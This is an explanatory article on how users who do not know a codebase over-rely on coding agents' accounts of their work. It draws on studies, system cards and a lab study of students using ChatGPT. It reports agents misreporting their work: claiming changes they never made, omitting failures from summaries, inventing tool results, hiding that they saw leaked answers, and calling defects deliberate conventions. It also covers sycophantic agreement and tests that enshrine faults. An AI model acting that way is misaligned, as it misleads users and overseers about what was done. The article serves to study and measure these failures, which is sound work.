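# Over-reliance on an AI agent's framing by users who do not know the system

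## How accepting an agent's account can produce a false picture of a system

Over-reliance on an AI system is the acceptance of its output when that output is wrong. Much of the research on it concerns systems that offer a short suggestion, such as a diagnosis or the answer to a puzzle, which a person can take or leave. A coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands itself, gives people a good deal more to accept. Besides the changed files it leaves an account of the task: what caused the problem, how the relevant part of the system works, what the agent changed and whether the change succeeded. (A chatbot can supply an account too, but it only replies with text.)

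Someone who knows a system can check an agent's account against what they already know, but many people turn to an agent because they lack that knowledge. The system may be a codebase, library, dataset or tool whose workings they did not know before the task, and the agent's account may be the only description of it they ever read. They use that account to build a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the system is built and how it will behave. Researchers have begun to measure how far such beliefs differ from the code.

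The framing in an agent's account defines what the problem is, which parts of the system matter, and what counts as done. Most of a user's false picture comes from this framing, because a user who accepts a wrong framing also accepts its assumptions about what is worth checking.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures over-reliance as the share of an AI's incorrect predictions that a person accepts. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting a correct output. The over-reliance measure excludes correct outputs, so accepting a correct account does not count as over-reliance, however careless the user was. If a user accepts twenty accounts without reading any of them closely and only one is wrong, the user's over-reliance is 100%, based on that one account. Accepting an account unchecked is always a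 risk, but it is over-reliance only when the account is wrong, so measuring over-reliance requires knowing which accounts were wrong.

Users who agree with a wrong output might also have given the same answer without the AI. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) addressed this by choosing cases where the AI was wrong and most people working alone in a pilot had given a different answer. This is much harder to do with unfamiliar code, because users usually have no answer of their own.

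Automation bias is the general tendency to over-rely on automated systems. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review that found it across research fields. The paper also cites a study, older than today's language models, in which spreadsheet users were far more likely to mistake a wrong value for a correct one than the reverse.

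### An invented example: the missing orders

In this invented example, a shop manager gets a report each morning of the previous day's orders. One morning the report lists 960 orders, while the warehouse's list for the same day has 1,000. The manager has never looked at the code behind the report, and asks a coding agent to find the missing 40.

The agent replies that the problem is time zones. It says the server's clock runs three hours ahead of the shop's, so an order placed at 10 p.m. is stamped 1 a.m. and left out of that day's report. The agent extends the report's time window to 3 a.m. and reruns it. The new total is 1,000. The manager reads the explanation, sees that the total matches, and accepts the fix.

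The total is about the only thing in this account that is right. The server keeps shop time already. A filter elsewhere in the code removes every order without a recorded payment, and 40 customers that day had chosen to pay on delivery. The 40 orders that the wider window let in belong to the early hours of the next day. (The exact match may look contrived. But an agent that tries several window widths and stops when the total comes out right could produce one quite easily.)

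If the manager compares only the totals, they will match. Comparing order numbers would reveal the problem, because the report and the warehouse's list each contain 40 that the other lacks. This second comparison takes little technical skill, but the manager has no reason to make it, since according to the agent only the report's total was wrong.

A single wrong fact would have been easier to discover. If the agent had correctly blamed a payment filter but named the wrong file, the manager, or a programmer helping out, would have opened the file, found no filter and gone back to ask. "This is a time-zone problem" sends people to the code that handles dates, where they find real date handling that looks as though it could be faulty. It also leads them to try orders from late at night and to treat a total of 1,000 as the sign that they have finished. None of this directs them to the payment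 filter.

The manager now holds some false beliefs, including that the server's clock runs ahead and that the report now covers all of the day's orders. They also have a gap, meaning a behaviour of the system about which they have no belief at all, because it has never occurred to them that the report treats paid and unpaid orders differently. Finding the false beliefs and finding the gap take different questions. The manager will confidently say no if asked whether the server keeps shop time, and anyone who knows the system can correct them. The gap appears when they are asked to explain how the report works, because they will leave out the filter, but a listener who does not know about the filter either will not notice the omission.

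Gaps also tend to become false beliefs later. When the accountant asks whether the figures include pay-on-delivery sales, the manager will probably say yes, because the report is "complete now". Meanwhile, the next day's report counts its first three hours of orders a second time, and the monthly total becomes increasingly overstated.

### Independent checks, and tests that share the mistake

An independent check does not assume that the agent's framing is right, so it can fail if the framing is wrong. Comparing individual order numbers is an independent check in this case. Comparing totals assumes that a report with the right number of orders contains the right orders, so it was not independent on the day in question, when the number of early-morning orders happened to equal the number of pay-on-delivery orders. On a different day, those numbers would probably differ and the totals would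 not match. Whether a check is independent therefore depends on the particular mistake as well as the kind of check. Comparing order numbers, for example, would miss a wrong price.

Asking the agent to explain itself again adds very little. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies of programmers who validated a model's code only by asking the model to explain its choices, and other work that found such explanations can be wrong even when the model has just written the code.

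Tests written by the agent can repeat the mistake in its account. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected one. In the shop, the agent might add a test that creates an order stamped one in the morning and requires the previous day's report to include it. The test passes, but it contains no pay-on-delivery order, because the agent's framing gives no reason to include one. If a programmer later restores the correct time window, this test will fail, and it will look as though the programmer has broken something.

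Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests written by a model treat a fault as correct behaviour. They took 145 pull requests (code changes proposed for review) from three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults in them that the projects' own tests did not catch. They then gave the model Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code and the faulty new code and had it write tests. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests asserted the faulty behaviour as correct, while 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. Most of the others passed on both the faulty and the correct version, or failed on both. In one SciPy case, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so that an ordinary default call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

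Even the 2.4% to 4.8% is higher than the usual practice would achieve. Test generators normally keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given, so they discard any test that exposes a fault in that code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests so that they could count them. On the other hand, the faults were artificial, the model was small, and it worked from the code without a separate statement of what the code was meant to do.

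An agent's own tests can be poor evidence that its software works, even when it has written requirements. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents explicit requirements for software features to build in successive stages, and scored each stage with tests that the agents never saw. The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own last test passing. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The strongest agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed the hidden tests almost as often after failing its own last test (68.1% of stages) as after passing it (68.6%).

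Some of these failures came from errors carried over from earlier stages. But Wang and colleagues also found 239 stages, with no failure immediately before them, in which the agent's tests covered every stated criterion and passed but the hidden tests failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused just over half of these failures. An agent that misreads a requirement writes the misreading into both the code and the test. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports the same pattern in a system that refines its code against tests it wrote itself. In most of the system's failed cases, the code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's.

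There is a little evidence that keeping the code out of sight while writing the expected results helps. In a pilot on ten bugs, Ma and Nasir U. (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had five models write expected results from a plain-language business requirement alone, and the results followed the requirement more closely than they followed the program. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) is less encouraging, since model-written test suites caught at most about 30% of faults even when the models had an explicit specification and inputs that triggered the fault.

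Some tests could hardly fail, regardless of the framing. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes one that GPT-5.4 wrote for a mail-handling function. The test used a mailbox of messages that the program had already seen, for which the correct answer is 0. It passed on the original function, and it still passed after the evaluators replaced the function's whole body with an instruction to return 0.

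Even a check that somebody else wrote may not be independent. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to the web framework Django that is similar to the orders example. Programs often hold back output for a moment, and a "flush" command sends it out at once. In Django an explicit flush had no effect, and the task was to make it work. The model, a version of Qwen, instead added a flush to the separate function that writes text, so the explicit command still did nothing. Django's own test writes some text, flushes, writes again and then checks whether any flush has occurred. The test passed because writing the text had triggered one. When Gao cleared the record after the first write and then issued the flush command alone, nothing came through. The repair also broke output objects that can write but have no flush of their own, which had worked until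 then. This is one patch for one issue, so it does not show how common such cases are. But the Django developers wrote that test, and it still did not distinguish the explicit flush from the one triggered by writing, much as a manager cannot tell from a total of 1,000 which orders are in it.

Using software for its real purpose often provides an independent check. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents rebuilt standard command-line utilities, including make, which builds programs from source code. All of the agents' tests for make passed, yet the new version could at first build little beyond a simple C program. Attempts to build real software exposed the missing features, and adding them took about another week. The real software did not depend on the agents' reading of the specification, so trying to build it could show where that reading was wrong.

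### Why newcomers check less

An independent check can be as simple as comparing two lists, yet people don't make many of them. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is more a choice than a fixed flaw of human thinking, and that people make this choice by weighing the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. The simplified model below is based on this idea, but the formula is not theirs and the numbers are invented.

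Let p be the user's estimate of the chance that the account is wrong, L the hours the user loses if an error goes unnoticed, c the hours a check takes, and d the chance that the check finds an error if there is one. A user who accepts the account unchecked loses p × L hours on average. A user who checks it spends c hours and loses, on average, another p × (1 − d) × L hours to errors the check misses. Checking therefore saves time on average when p × d × L is greater than c.

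| User | p | d | L | Expected saving (p × d × L) | Cost of check (c) | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the system | 0.05 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 hours | 0.2 hours | Yes |
| Newcomer | 0.05 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.15 hours | 3 hours | No |
| Newcomer after a warning | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.9 hours | 3 hours | No |

The two users have the same opinion of the agent and the same amount to lose, but the first knows where to look and would recognise an error, while the newcomer has to spend most of a morning learning how the report works and may still miss the filter. A warning that agents often make mistakes raises p but doesn't change d or c. Even if the newcomer were certain that the account was wrong, the expected benefit of checking would only equal the effort, since 1 × 0.3 × 10 is 3. (Such a person would presumably reject the account or ask for another, but the model leaves out those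 options.) The limited effect of a warning fits a finding that O'Brien and colleagues cite, in which beginning programmers assumed that an AI model's code was correct even after researchers had told them it might contain bugs.

In the experiments behind the cost-benefit idea, participants had to pick a maze's true exit from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When they saw only the suggestion, over-reliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. In the hardest mazes, highlighting the AI's route as a line reduced over-reliance. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to fifty cents also reduced over-reliance. In the model, the highlighted line reduces c and the larger bonus raises L.

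Zhang and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. Their 200 participants guessed people's professions from short biographies, with an AI's suggestion and, for about half of them, highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The highlights reduced over-reliance on easy decisions, but the effect vanished as the decisions got harder. The decisions in the two studies were hard in different ways, though. A big maze takes effort to check, but anyone who follows a wrong route can see that it goes through a wall. In a difficult biography, more than one profession is plausible, and highlighting some words does not help a reader who can't tell which is right. An unfamiliar codebase is probably hard in both ways. It takes a long time to read, and the date-handling code in the shop's report seems as plausible a cause as the payment filter. A clearer explanation from the agent may reduce c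 without much effect on d. Neither study involved code, so this is an inference.

The model also treats p as a fresh judgement about each account, which is generous to users. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely analyse each suggestion and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. They therefore tried cognitive forcing, which uses interface designs that make people think before accepting an answer. People's rules depend partly on what they believe about the tool. A user who thinks an assistant has looked up a library's official documentation will trust its answer more than one who knows it is working from training data. O'Brien and colleagues found 450 Python-related conversations in which the user's request presupposed something the assistant could not do, such as opening a web page or running code. The conversations date from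 2023 and 2024, and many current tools can do these things, but users still have to know which of them a given tool did before it answered.

L covers only what the user expects to lose. If a mistake will harm a colleague or a volunteer maintainer instead, L is small and checking is worth the user's effort even less often.

A wrong framing does its damage by distorting users' estimates of d, which they base partly on what the agent has told them about the problem. The manager in the example might well compare the two totals before accepting the fix. The comparison takes two minutes, and a manager who believes the report's only fault was a wrong total would think it almost certain to catch an error. By the manager's own estimates the check is well worth making, but its real chance of finding the mistake on that day is zero.

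## How often coding agents misdescribe their own work

How much checking an agent's account deserves depends on how often such accounts are wrong. Pull requests are useful for measuring this because the agent's description and its code changes are both public. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents made to projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. All the requests were closed by the time of the study, though not all had been merged into the project.

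### How the mismatch score works

Reading that many pull requests by hand would take too long, so Gong and colleagues calculated a similarity score, s, for each one:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The score and its three parts, scope, file type and task type, all run from 0 to 1. Scope is higher when the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. File type is higher when the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. Task type is higher when the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. File type has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence of a problem, such as a description that mentions new tests when the agent changed no test files.

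A score below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch. Suppose an agent's description of a bug fix is about the right length and reads like a bug fix, but mentions new tests that don't exist. The three parts might be 0.9, 0 (for file type) and 0.9, which gives 0.27 + 0 + 0.27 = 0.54, a serious mismatch. Every request with a 0 for file type falls below the threshold, because the other two parts can contribute at most 0.6. When the file types match perfectly, a request falls below it only if the other two parts add up to less than 0.7 out of a possible 2.

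### Wrong descriptions in 23,247 pull requests

The score flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%. The rate varied about twentyfold between agents.

| Agent | Requests | Flagged | Share flagged | Accepted when flagged | Accepted when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
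| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of agents. Codex made 72% of the requests and had a low flag rate, while Copilot made 12% of them but accounted for 58% of the flags. Gong and colleagues did not score any requests written by people, so their figures can't show whether agents describe their changes less accurately than human programmers.

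Two annotators classified the mismatches in 432 requests whose descriptions were partly or clearly wrong. This group overlaps with the 406 but also includes milder cases. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had never made, which gives a reader who doesn't know the code a false belief about it. Another 22.0% understated the change by leaving out something significant, so the same reader would not learn about that part. A further 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text. Cursor's mismatches were mostly understatements (52.8%), and Copilot's were mostly claims of changes that it had not made (74.0%).

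Some of the flagged requests may be unfinished drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a request contains any changes, and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent writes down its plan and then stops, the request will describe changes that nobody made. This is unlikely to mislead a reviewer for long, since there is no code to merge.

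### How far to trust the 1.7%

Gong and colleagues checked the score against 600 requests that two of them had labelled by hand. Its precision was 0.742, so about three in four of the requests it flagged had a clearly wrong description. Its recall was 0.548, so it found a little over half of the clearly wrong descriptions. These ratios imply that the sample contained 42 such descriptions, of which the score found 23, and that it flagged another 8 requests by mistake. An alternative method, which used a language model to compare the meaning of the description and the code, did much worse. It flagged 60% of all requests in the study, and only about one in twelve of its flags in the labelled sample was right.

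The true rate is probably higher than 1.7%. If the score missed wrong descriptions as often in the full set as it did among the sample's unflagged requests, the full set would contain about 1,060 wrong descriptions, or 4.6%. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the sample to cover the whole range of scores rather than at random.

A more serious limitation is that the score compares wording with file types and the size of the change, so it cannot detect a wrong explanation of a bug. A pull request for the time-zone fix in the missing-orders example would have scored close to 1 if its description was the right length, mentioned the right kind of file and read like a bug fix, even though the agent had the cause wrong. The 1.7% therefore mostly measures whether agents describe their changes correctly. It gives almost no information about how often they are wrong about the cause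 of a problem or how the system works, which are the things a newcomer is least able to check.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues call this "51.7% lower", but the difference is 51.7 percentage points, a relative drop of about 65%. Much of the gap comes from Copilot, since maintainers merged only 8 of its 234 flagged requests. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%.

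The gap remained when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but it is only a correlation and doesn't establish that reviewers notice wrong descriptions and reject them. Flagged requests received slightly fewer comments than the others (0.37 on average, against 0.64), which fits abandoned drafts at least as well as it fits alert reviewers. Maintainers also reject requests for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the description, such as size in the case of one AI-written contribution to the OCaml programming language. They merged 115 of the flagged requests, though some may have ignored the description and read the diff, a line-by-line display of what a change adds and removes.

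### What users complain about

Users' reports cover more kinds of wrong account than the score can. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from what the user expected, and excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task.

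The researchers built a first set of categories from 120 posts, 15 from each community. They then had a language model search larger and larger samples for failures that fit none of them, and reviewed its suggestions by hand until no new categories appeared, ending with 23. A classifier based on the same model then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

The most common kind of wrong account, at 10.3% of the failures, was what Mittal and colleagues call execution misrepresentation, in which the agent reports doing something it did not do. One user found that an agent had reported the work was done but had left one of 15 files unchanged. In another 3.2%, the agent misdescribed its working environment, such as what exists there. Confidence miscalibration, where an agent expresses more certainty than it should, made up 3.6%, and self-evaluation bias, where it rates its own work too favourably,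 made up 0.5%.

These percentages are shares of the failures that people chose to post about. They don't measure how often agents fail, and they are a poor guide to which failures are common. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, each participant read scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced something similar. Of the 17 asked about confidence miscalibration, 13 said they had. Across all 23 categories, a failure's share of the Reddit reports had practically no correlation with the share of survey participants who had experienced it.

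Reports of this kind also leave out users who never discovered that an agent's account was false, and users who don't know the system are less likely to discover it. The survey gives some support for this concern. Participants tended to expect the failures they rated as most serious to be the hardest to notice, and they rated execution misrepresentation as both serious and hard to notice. Participants who had experienced a failure also rated it as easier to notice than did those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for, or people may remember only the failures they were able to spot.

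### What Anthropic's own tests measure

Most users never read the complete record of what an agent did, but developers can compare it with the agent's final report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of these comparisons in its system cards, the documents that describe its tests of a new model.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) measures how often models misreported their work during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. An automated classifier flagged attempts in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of training tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too low, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut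 cases. They also come from training tasks rather than work for real users.

Another test gives much higher rates. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, Anthropic describes giving models the record of a coding task in which something had gone wrong, such as a failed test or a requested feature that the agent had left out. The model then had to summarise the work as if it were its own, in a status report or a pull request description. Some requests were neutral, and others began by praising the work. Anthropic counted a summary as dishonest if it did not mention the failures.

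Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports the card's rates as 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, had a slightly lower rate than Fable 5, at 3.7%.

Sonnet 4.6 has a misreporting rate of 0.46% on one test and 65.2% on the other. The higher figure counts reports that merely leave out a failure, while the lower counts only those that plainly contradict the record. The lower figure is also a share of all episodes, including those in which nothing went wrong. The higher figure covers only tasks with a failure, and Anthropic deliberately chose records in which the original model had misled the user. Neither figure is an estimate of how often users receive a false report. But the rate that matters for over-reliance is the one for tasks that have gone wrong, and the older models'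 rates on those tasks were very high.

The June card also reports how often models invent results. Anthropic gave models 500 prompts that asked them to run code, read a file or query a database, but gave them no tool for doing so. O'Brien and colleagues had found users making similar requests of chatbots. Mythos 5 avoided making up a result 87% of the time, and Opus 4.8 95% of the time. Anthropic had selected the prompts from cases in which Opus 4.6 made up a result, so they were harder than normal ones.

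An agent can report its result truthfully and still leave out how it obtained it. In another of the June tests, models worked on problems whose answers they could come across in restricted files. Even when instructed to report seeing leaked information, Mythos 5 failed to do so in around 25% of the episodes in which it had seen some.

Newer models do better on several of these measures. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) describes large improvements in how often the model discloses its own bad or lazy work. Opus 5 also pointed out the flaw in every task in a set of data-analysis tasks with faulty data or code. These tests were small, though, and the card also includes a case from an early version of the model that would be easy for a user to miss. While auditing expenses, the model worked out that two overlapping rules applied to one receipt, so adding both charges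 would count the receipt twice. In its reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. This caution, which applies to all such results, appears in a September 9 update to the section on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

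An agent's account of its work can mislead without containing a false statement. In one of the June data-analysis tests, a user asked for a median age to be added to a script's output. The existing script counted two of the 42 people as 0 years old because their ages were missing, which lowered the average age from 37.0 to 35.24. Opus 4.8 corrected the average and told the user what it had changed. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them the script's "convention", although it mentioned that they lowered both the average and the median and offered to change them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was generally more likely than Opus 4.8 to present such defects as deliberate choices. Someone who knew the data would probably recognise the zeros as a mistake, but a newcomer could easily take "convention" to mean that the script's author had a good reason for them.

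## Junior developers changing an unfamiliar codebase with ChatGPT

Researchers have to watch people at work to find out what happens when someone receives a wrong account and has to work with it, because error rates don't show this. Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, 2026) did so in two laboratory studies with nearly the same task. The smaller study took place between February and May 2025, and its results appeared in May 2026. It had only ten participants, but the researchers followed them closely enough to reconstruct how particular misunderstandings began and what became of them.

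The ten participants were advanced students with some experience in industry. Each had a three-hour session to repair user registration in an unfamiliar codebase of 35,000 lines and 227 files. They had to make the registration page (the front end) send a user's details to a program on the server (the back end), and make that program save them in a database. Five could use ChatGPT with the model GPT-4o, and the other five could search the web but not use AI. The researchers recorded the screens, kept the chat logs and asked participants to think aloud. Afterwards each participant sketched the relevant parts of the system, and the researchers rated their comprehension as low, medium or high.

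The study used ChatGPT as a chatbot rather than a coding agent, so it had only what participants typed or pasted into it. A participant who pasted in a single function had already decided which part of the system mattered, and so had supplied some of the framing. A coding agent could have searched the files for everything connected to that function, and might have avoided some of the mistakes described below. But the students had to put each suggestion into the code themselves, so they looked at it at least once. An agent makes the edits itself, and a user who skips the diff doesn't see them. The study is therefore better evidence of how someone comes to accept a wrong explanation, and of what might have stopped them, than of how often agents mislead people, for which it is a poor guide.

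### P11 and the wrong label

P11, one of the students with ChatGPT, could not work out how to connect two functions. P11 first added log statements, which print a message when the program reaches them, to see what ran and in what order. They then gave up on this, pasted a snippet of the code into ChatGPT and relied on it to solve the problem.

The snippet was a controller, the part of a back end that handles requests from the web, but ChatGPT described it as a "service-level or database-layer function" and recommended calling it directly. Other code on the server can call a database function directly, but a controller needs a web request with the user's details, which the front end has to send. P11 made the recommended change, counted the subtask as done and moved on.

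The error appeared later, when P11 tested the application and the front end tried to call the controller directly. P11 spent the next hour on it, about half of their working time, and never finished the task. They kept going back to ChatGPT, pasting in a piece of code, asking whether it contained an error, and supplying the exact error message. ChatGPT answered each time, but P11 based every question on the same mistaken idea of the problem, and none of the answers changed it.

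Just before asking for help, P11 had abandoned a good independent check. Adding a log statement inside the function and trying to register a user would have shown whether the function was called and with what inputs. This test works for any kind of function, so it could have exposed the wrong label. P11 had also changed only one thing at that point. Reading the function's first line might have been enough, but only if a newcomer knew that a controller in this framework normally takes a request and a response as its inputs.

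The later test was also an independent check, and it correctly failed, but P11 still could not tell what the failure meant. In the cost-benefit model of checking, d is the chance that a check finds an error. P11's experience suggests that d has to be the chance that the check fails and that the user then connects the failure with the belief that caused it. Making that connection gets harder as the user builds more on the belief.

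### P3 and the belief that came back through the prompt

P3, who also had ChatGPT, read around in the codebase without getting much further, then picked out the files that needed to change, pasted them in and asked ChatGPT to complete the function. This worked well for a while, and P3 got through all the subtasks. But during these exchanges P3 had come to misunderstand how the registration page interacted with the other files. The misunderstanding had no effect while P3 was collecting code. The errors appeared in testing, after P3 had written everything.

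P3 then asked ChatGPT for help and described the system as they understood it. ChatGPT could not check this description against the rest of the codebase, so its advice was based on the same misunderstanding. The advice didn't help, and P3 gave up after nearly two hours. Their sketch lacked many of the components and had some of the connections wrong.

In this loop, a user puts a false belief in the prompt, and the chatbot's answer appears to agree with it. A user in P3's position could easily mistake this for confirmation from a second source, although the belief came from the user's own prompt.

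P3 could have broken the loop by testing the first subtask before starting the next, so that any error would have appeared soon after the change that caused it. The browser's developer tools would also have shown P3 which requests the registration page was sending to the server, regardless of what P3 or ChatGPT assumed. It might also have helped to give ChatGPT the files and the error message without any explanation, and ask what happens when someone submits the form. That check would have been only partly independent of P3's assumptions, because P3 would still have chosen the files.

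*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a study of programmers debugging with language models, gives similar advice. It tells programmers to watch for strong framing of their own, such as "the bug must be in the contract" (the statement of what a piece of code requires and guarantees), and to consider other hypotheses. It also warns of wrong early hypotheses from the model, which it reports seeing "again and again" and describes as the main cause of frustration. It adds that starting afresh is sometimes the best strategy.

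### An experiment on the loop

P3 is one person, and someone who misunderstands a system might fail for other reasons. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested part of the loop in a controlled experiment on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong.

The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each had to improve two small prediction models in which the researchers had planted four errors, such as badly unbalanced data. For one model they used a chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs, and for the other they used a chatbot without that instruction, which tended to correct them. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. Before the chatbot answered a question, a separate language model with access to the solutions identified the misconceptions in the question and passed them to the chatbot.

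Bo and colleagues scored the prediction model on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant it was as good as the fully repaired version. Participants averaged 49% with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. Yet 71% of participants noticed no difference between the chatbots, and they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable.

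Participants over-relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeing chatbot and 3% of those with the correcting one. These are shares of all interactions, whereas over-reliance is usually measured as a share of wrong outputs. Participants relied on the two chatbots to a similar degree overall, so the difference probably arose largely because the agreeing chatbot gave more bad advice.

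Participants also rated twelve statements about the task before and after using the chatbot, on a scale from confidently false to confidently true. With the agreeing chatbot, their confidence moved less towards the right answers. The number of statements they got right did not differ significantly, so the effect was mostly on how firmly they held their beliefs.

The gap between real chatbots is likely to be smaller. Bo and colleagues told one of their two chatbots to agree with the user, and gave both a list of the user's misconceptions that drew on an answer key, which no ordinary chatbot has. ChatGPT may have lacked the information to tell that P3's description was wrong, rather than being sycophantic. Either cause would leave the description unchallenged, but only sycophancy would leave it unchallenged once the chatbot had enough information to detect the error.

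The pilot sessions suggest an easy precaution, which is to ask about the code without stating a theory of what is wrong. When participants asked open questions, such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", the two chatbots behaved much alike, because the questions contained so little of the user's own belief. To get a difference, Bo and colleagues had to ask participants to write down their hypotheses first and encourage them to start from those. Leaving out a theory gives the chatbot less to agree with but also less to correct, since the correcting chatbot responded to beliefs that participants had stated.

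### How P10 escaped twice

P10, another of the five students with ChatGPT, had misunderstandings too, but finished the task in 75 minutes.

ChatGPT once correctly explained which function to change, but P10 misread the advice and changed a different one. When the code editor reported an error, P10 went back to ChatGPT, which kept to its original advice and told P10, with "100%" certainty, that they had not followed it. After some back-and-forth, P10 understood and changed the right function.

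ChatGPT's persistence helped because the advice was correct. A chatbot can be just as persistent and sound as certain when it is wrong, and P10 could not have told the difference from the tone. The error message was a better reason to stop and look, because the editor checks code against the rules of the language, regardless of anyone's theory. P10 could also have made a simple independent check by comparing the function name in the advice with the name of the function they had edited.

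On the other occasion, the advice itself was wrong. The codebase was in TypeScript, where an interface declares the fields that a piece of data must have, such as a name and an email address. P10 had left some of the interfaces out of the prompt, and ChatGPT suggested modifying one that was included. Instead of making the change straight away, P10 read further into the code and then gave ChatGPT the full set of interfaces. ChatGPT then proposed using a different interface, which was the right one.

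P10's prompt limited the discussion to certain interfaces, and the right one was not among them. Asking ChatGPT more about those interfaces would probably not have revealed the omission. Reading the code could have, because it contains all the interfaces, including those P10 had not thought to mention.

P10 had been less careful before these exchanges. They had asked ChatGPT for a plan and, in a separate prompt, for a detailed explanation of the reasons behind it. The explanation satisfied them, but the plan was wrong. P10 found out when the editor highlighted a problem in the code they had written from it.

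### Who finished the task

Three of the five participants with ChatGPT completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. Success depended strongly on how well participants understood the system.

| Comprehension | Finished with ChatGPT | Finished without AI |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Medium | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Low | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Both people with high comprehension finished and both with low comprehension failed, whether or not they had ChatGPT. Results with and without ChatGPT differed only among people with moderate comprehension. The researchers raise the possibility, for further study, that ChatGPT can help someone with a moderate understanding finish.

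Ten people are too few to show that ChatGPT helped. Four of them finished, three with ChatGPT and one without. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have finished in either group, chance alone would produce a lead at least this large for ChatGPT about 26% of the time (55 of the 210 ways to distribute four finishers across two groups of five). For the six people with medium comprehension, the equivalent figure is 20% (3 of 15 ways). The result also depends heavily on P7, who had ChatGPT and finished just before the time ran out. If P7 had been slightly slower, two people with ChatGPT and one without would have finished.

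The participants also differed in how well they knew the programming language and the tools, and those who failed tended to struggle with these. The researchers rated comprehension after the task, so finishing could have partly caused high comprehension. Someone who has just seen registration work from end to end may draw a better sketch of it.

Participants without AI also got stuck on false beliefs. P5 failed to notice that the front end and the back end ran at different addresses on the computer, and never questioned their own understanding of the system. Nine of the ten participants got stuck at some point. Only P9, who had no AI, did not, and P9 was also the fastest, at 29 minutes. P9 began by trying out the existing registration page and tracing what the code did from there.

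ChatGPT sometimes corrected a user's misunderstanding too, as it did with P10's wrong function. P2 had nearly finished the code when the application reported an error on registering a user. ChatGPT explained that the email address was already in the database. P2 did not believe this until they added some log statements and confirmed it. The check took little effort and let them fix the code. P7, by contrast, lost about half an hour following ChatGPT's generic instructions on running a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it), then used log statements instead.

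### Three types of user

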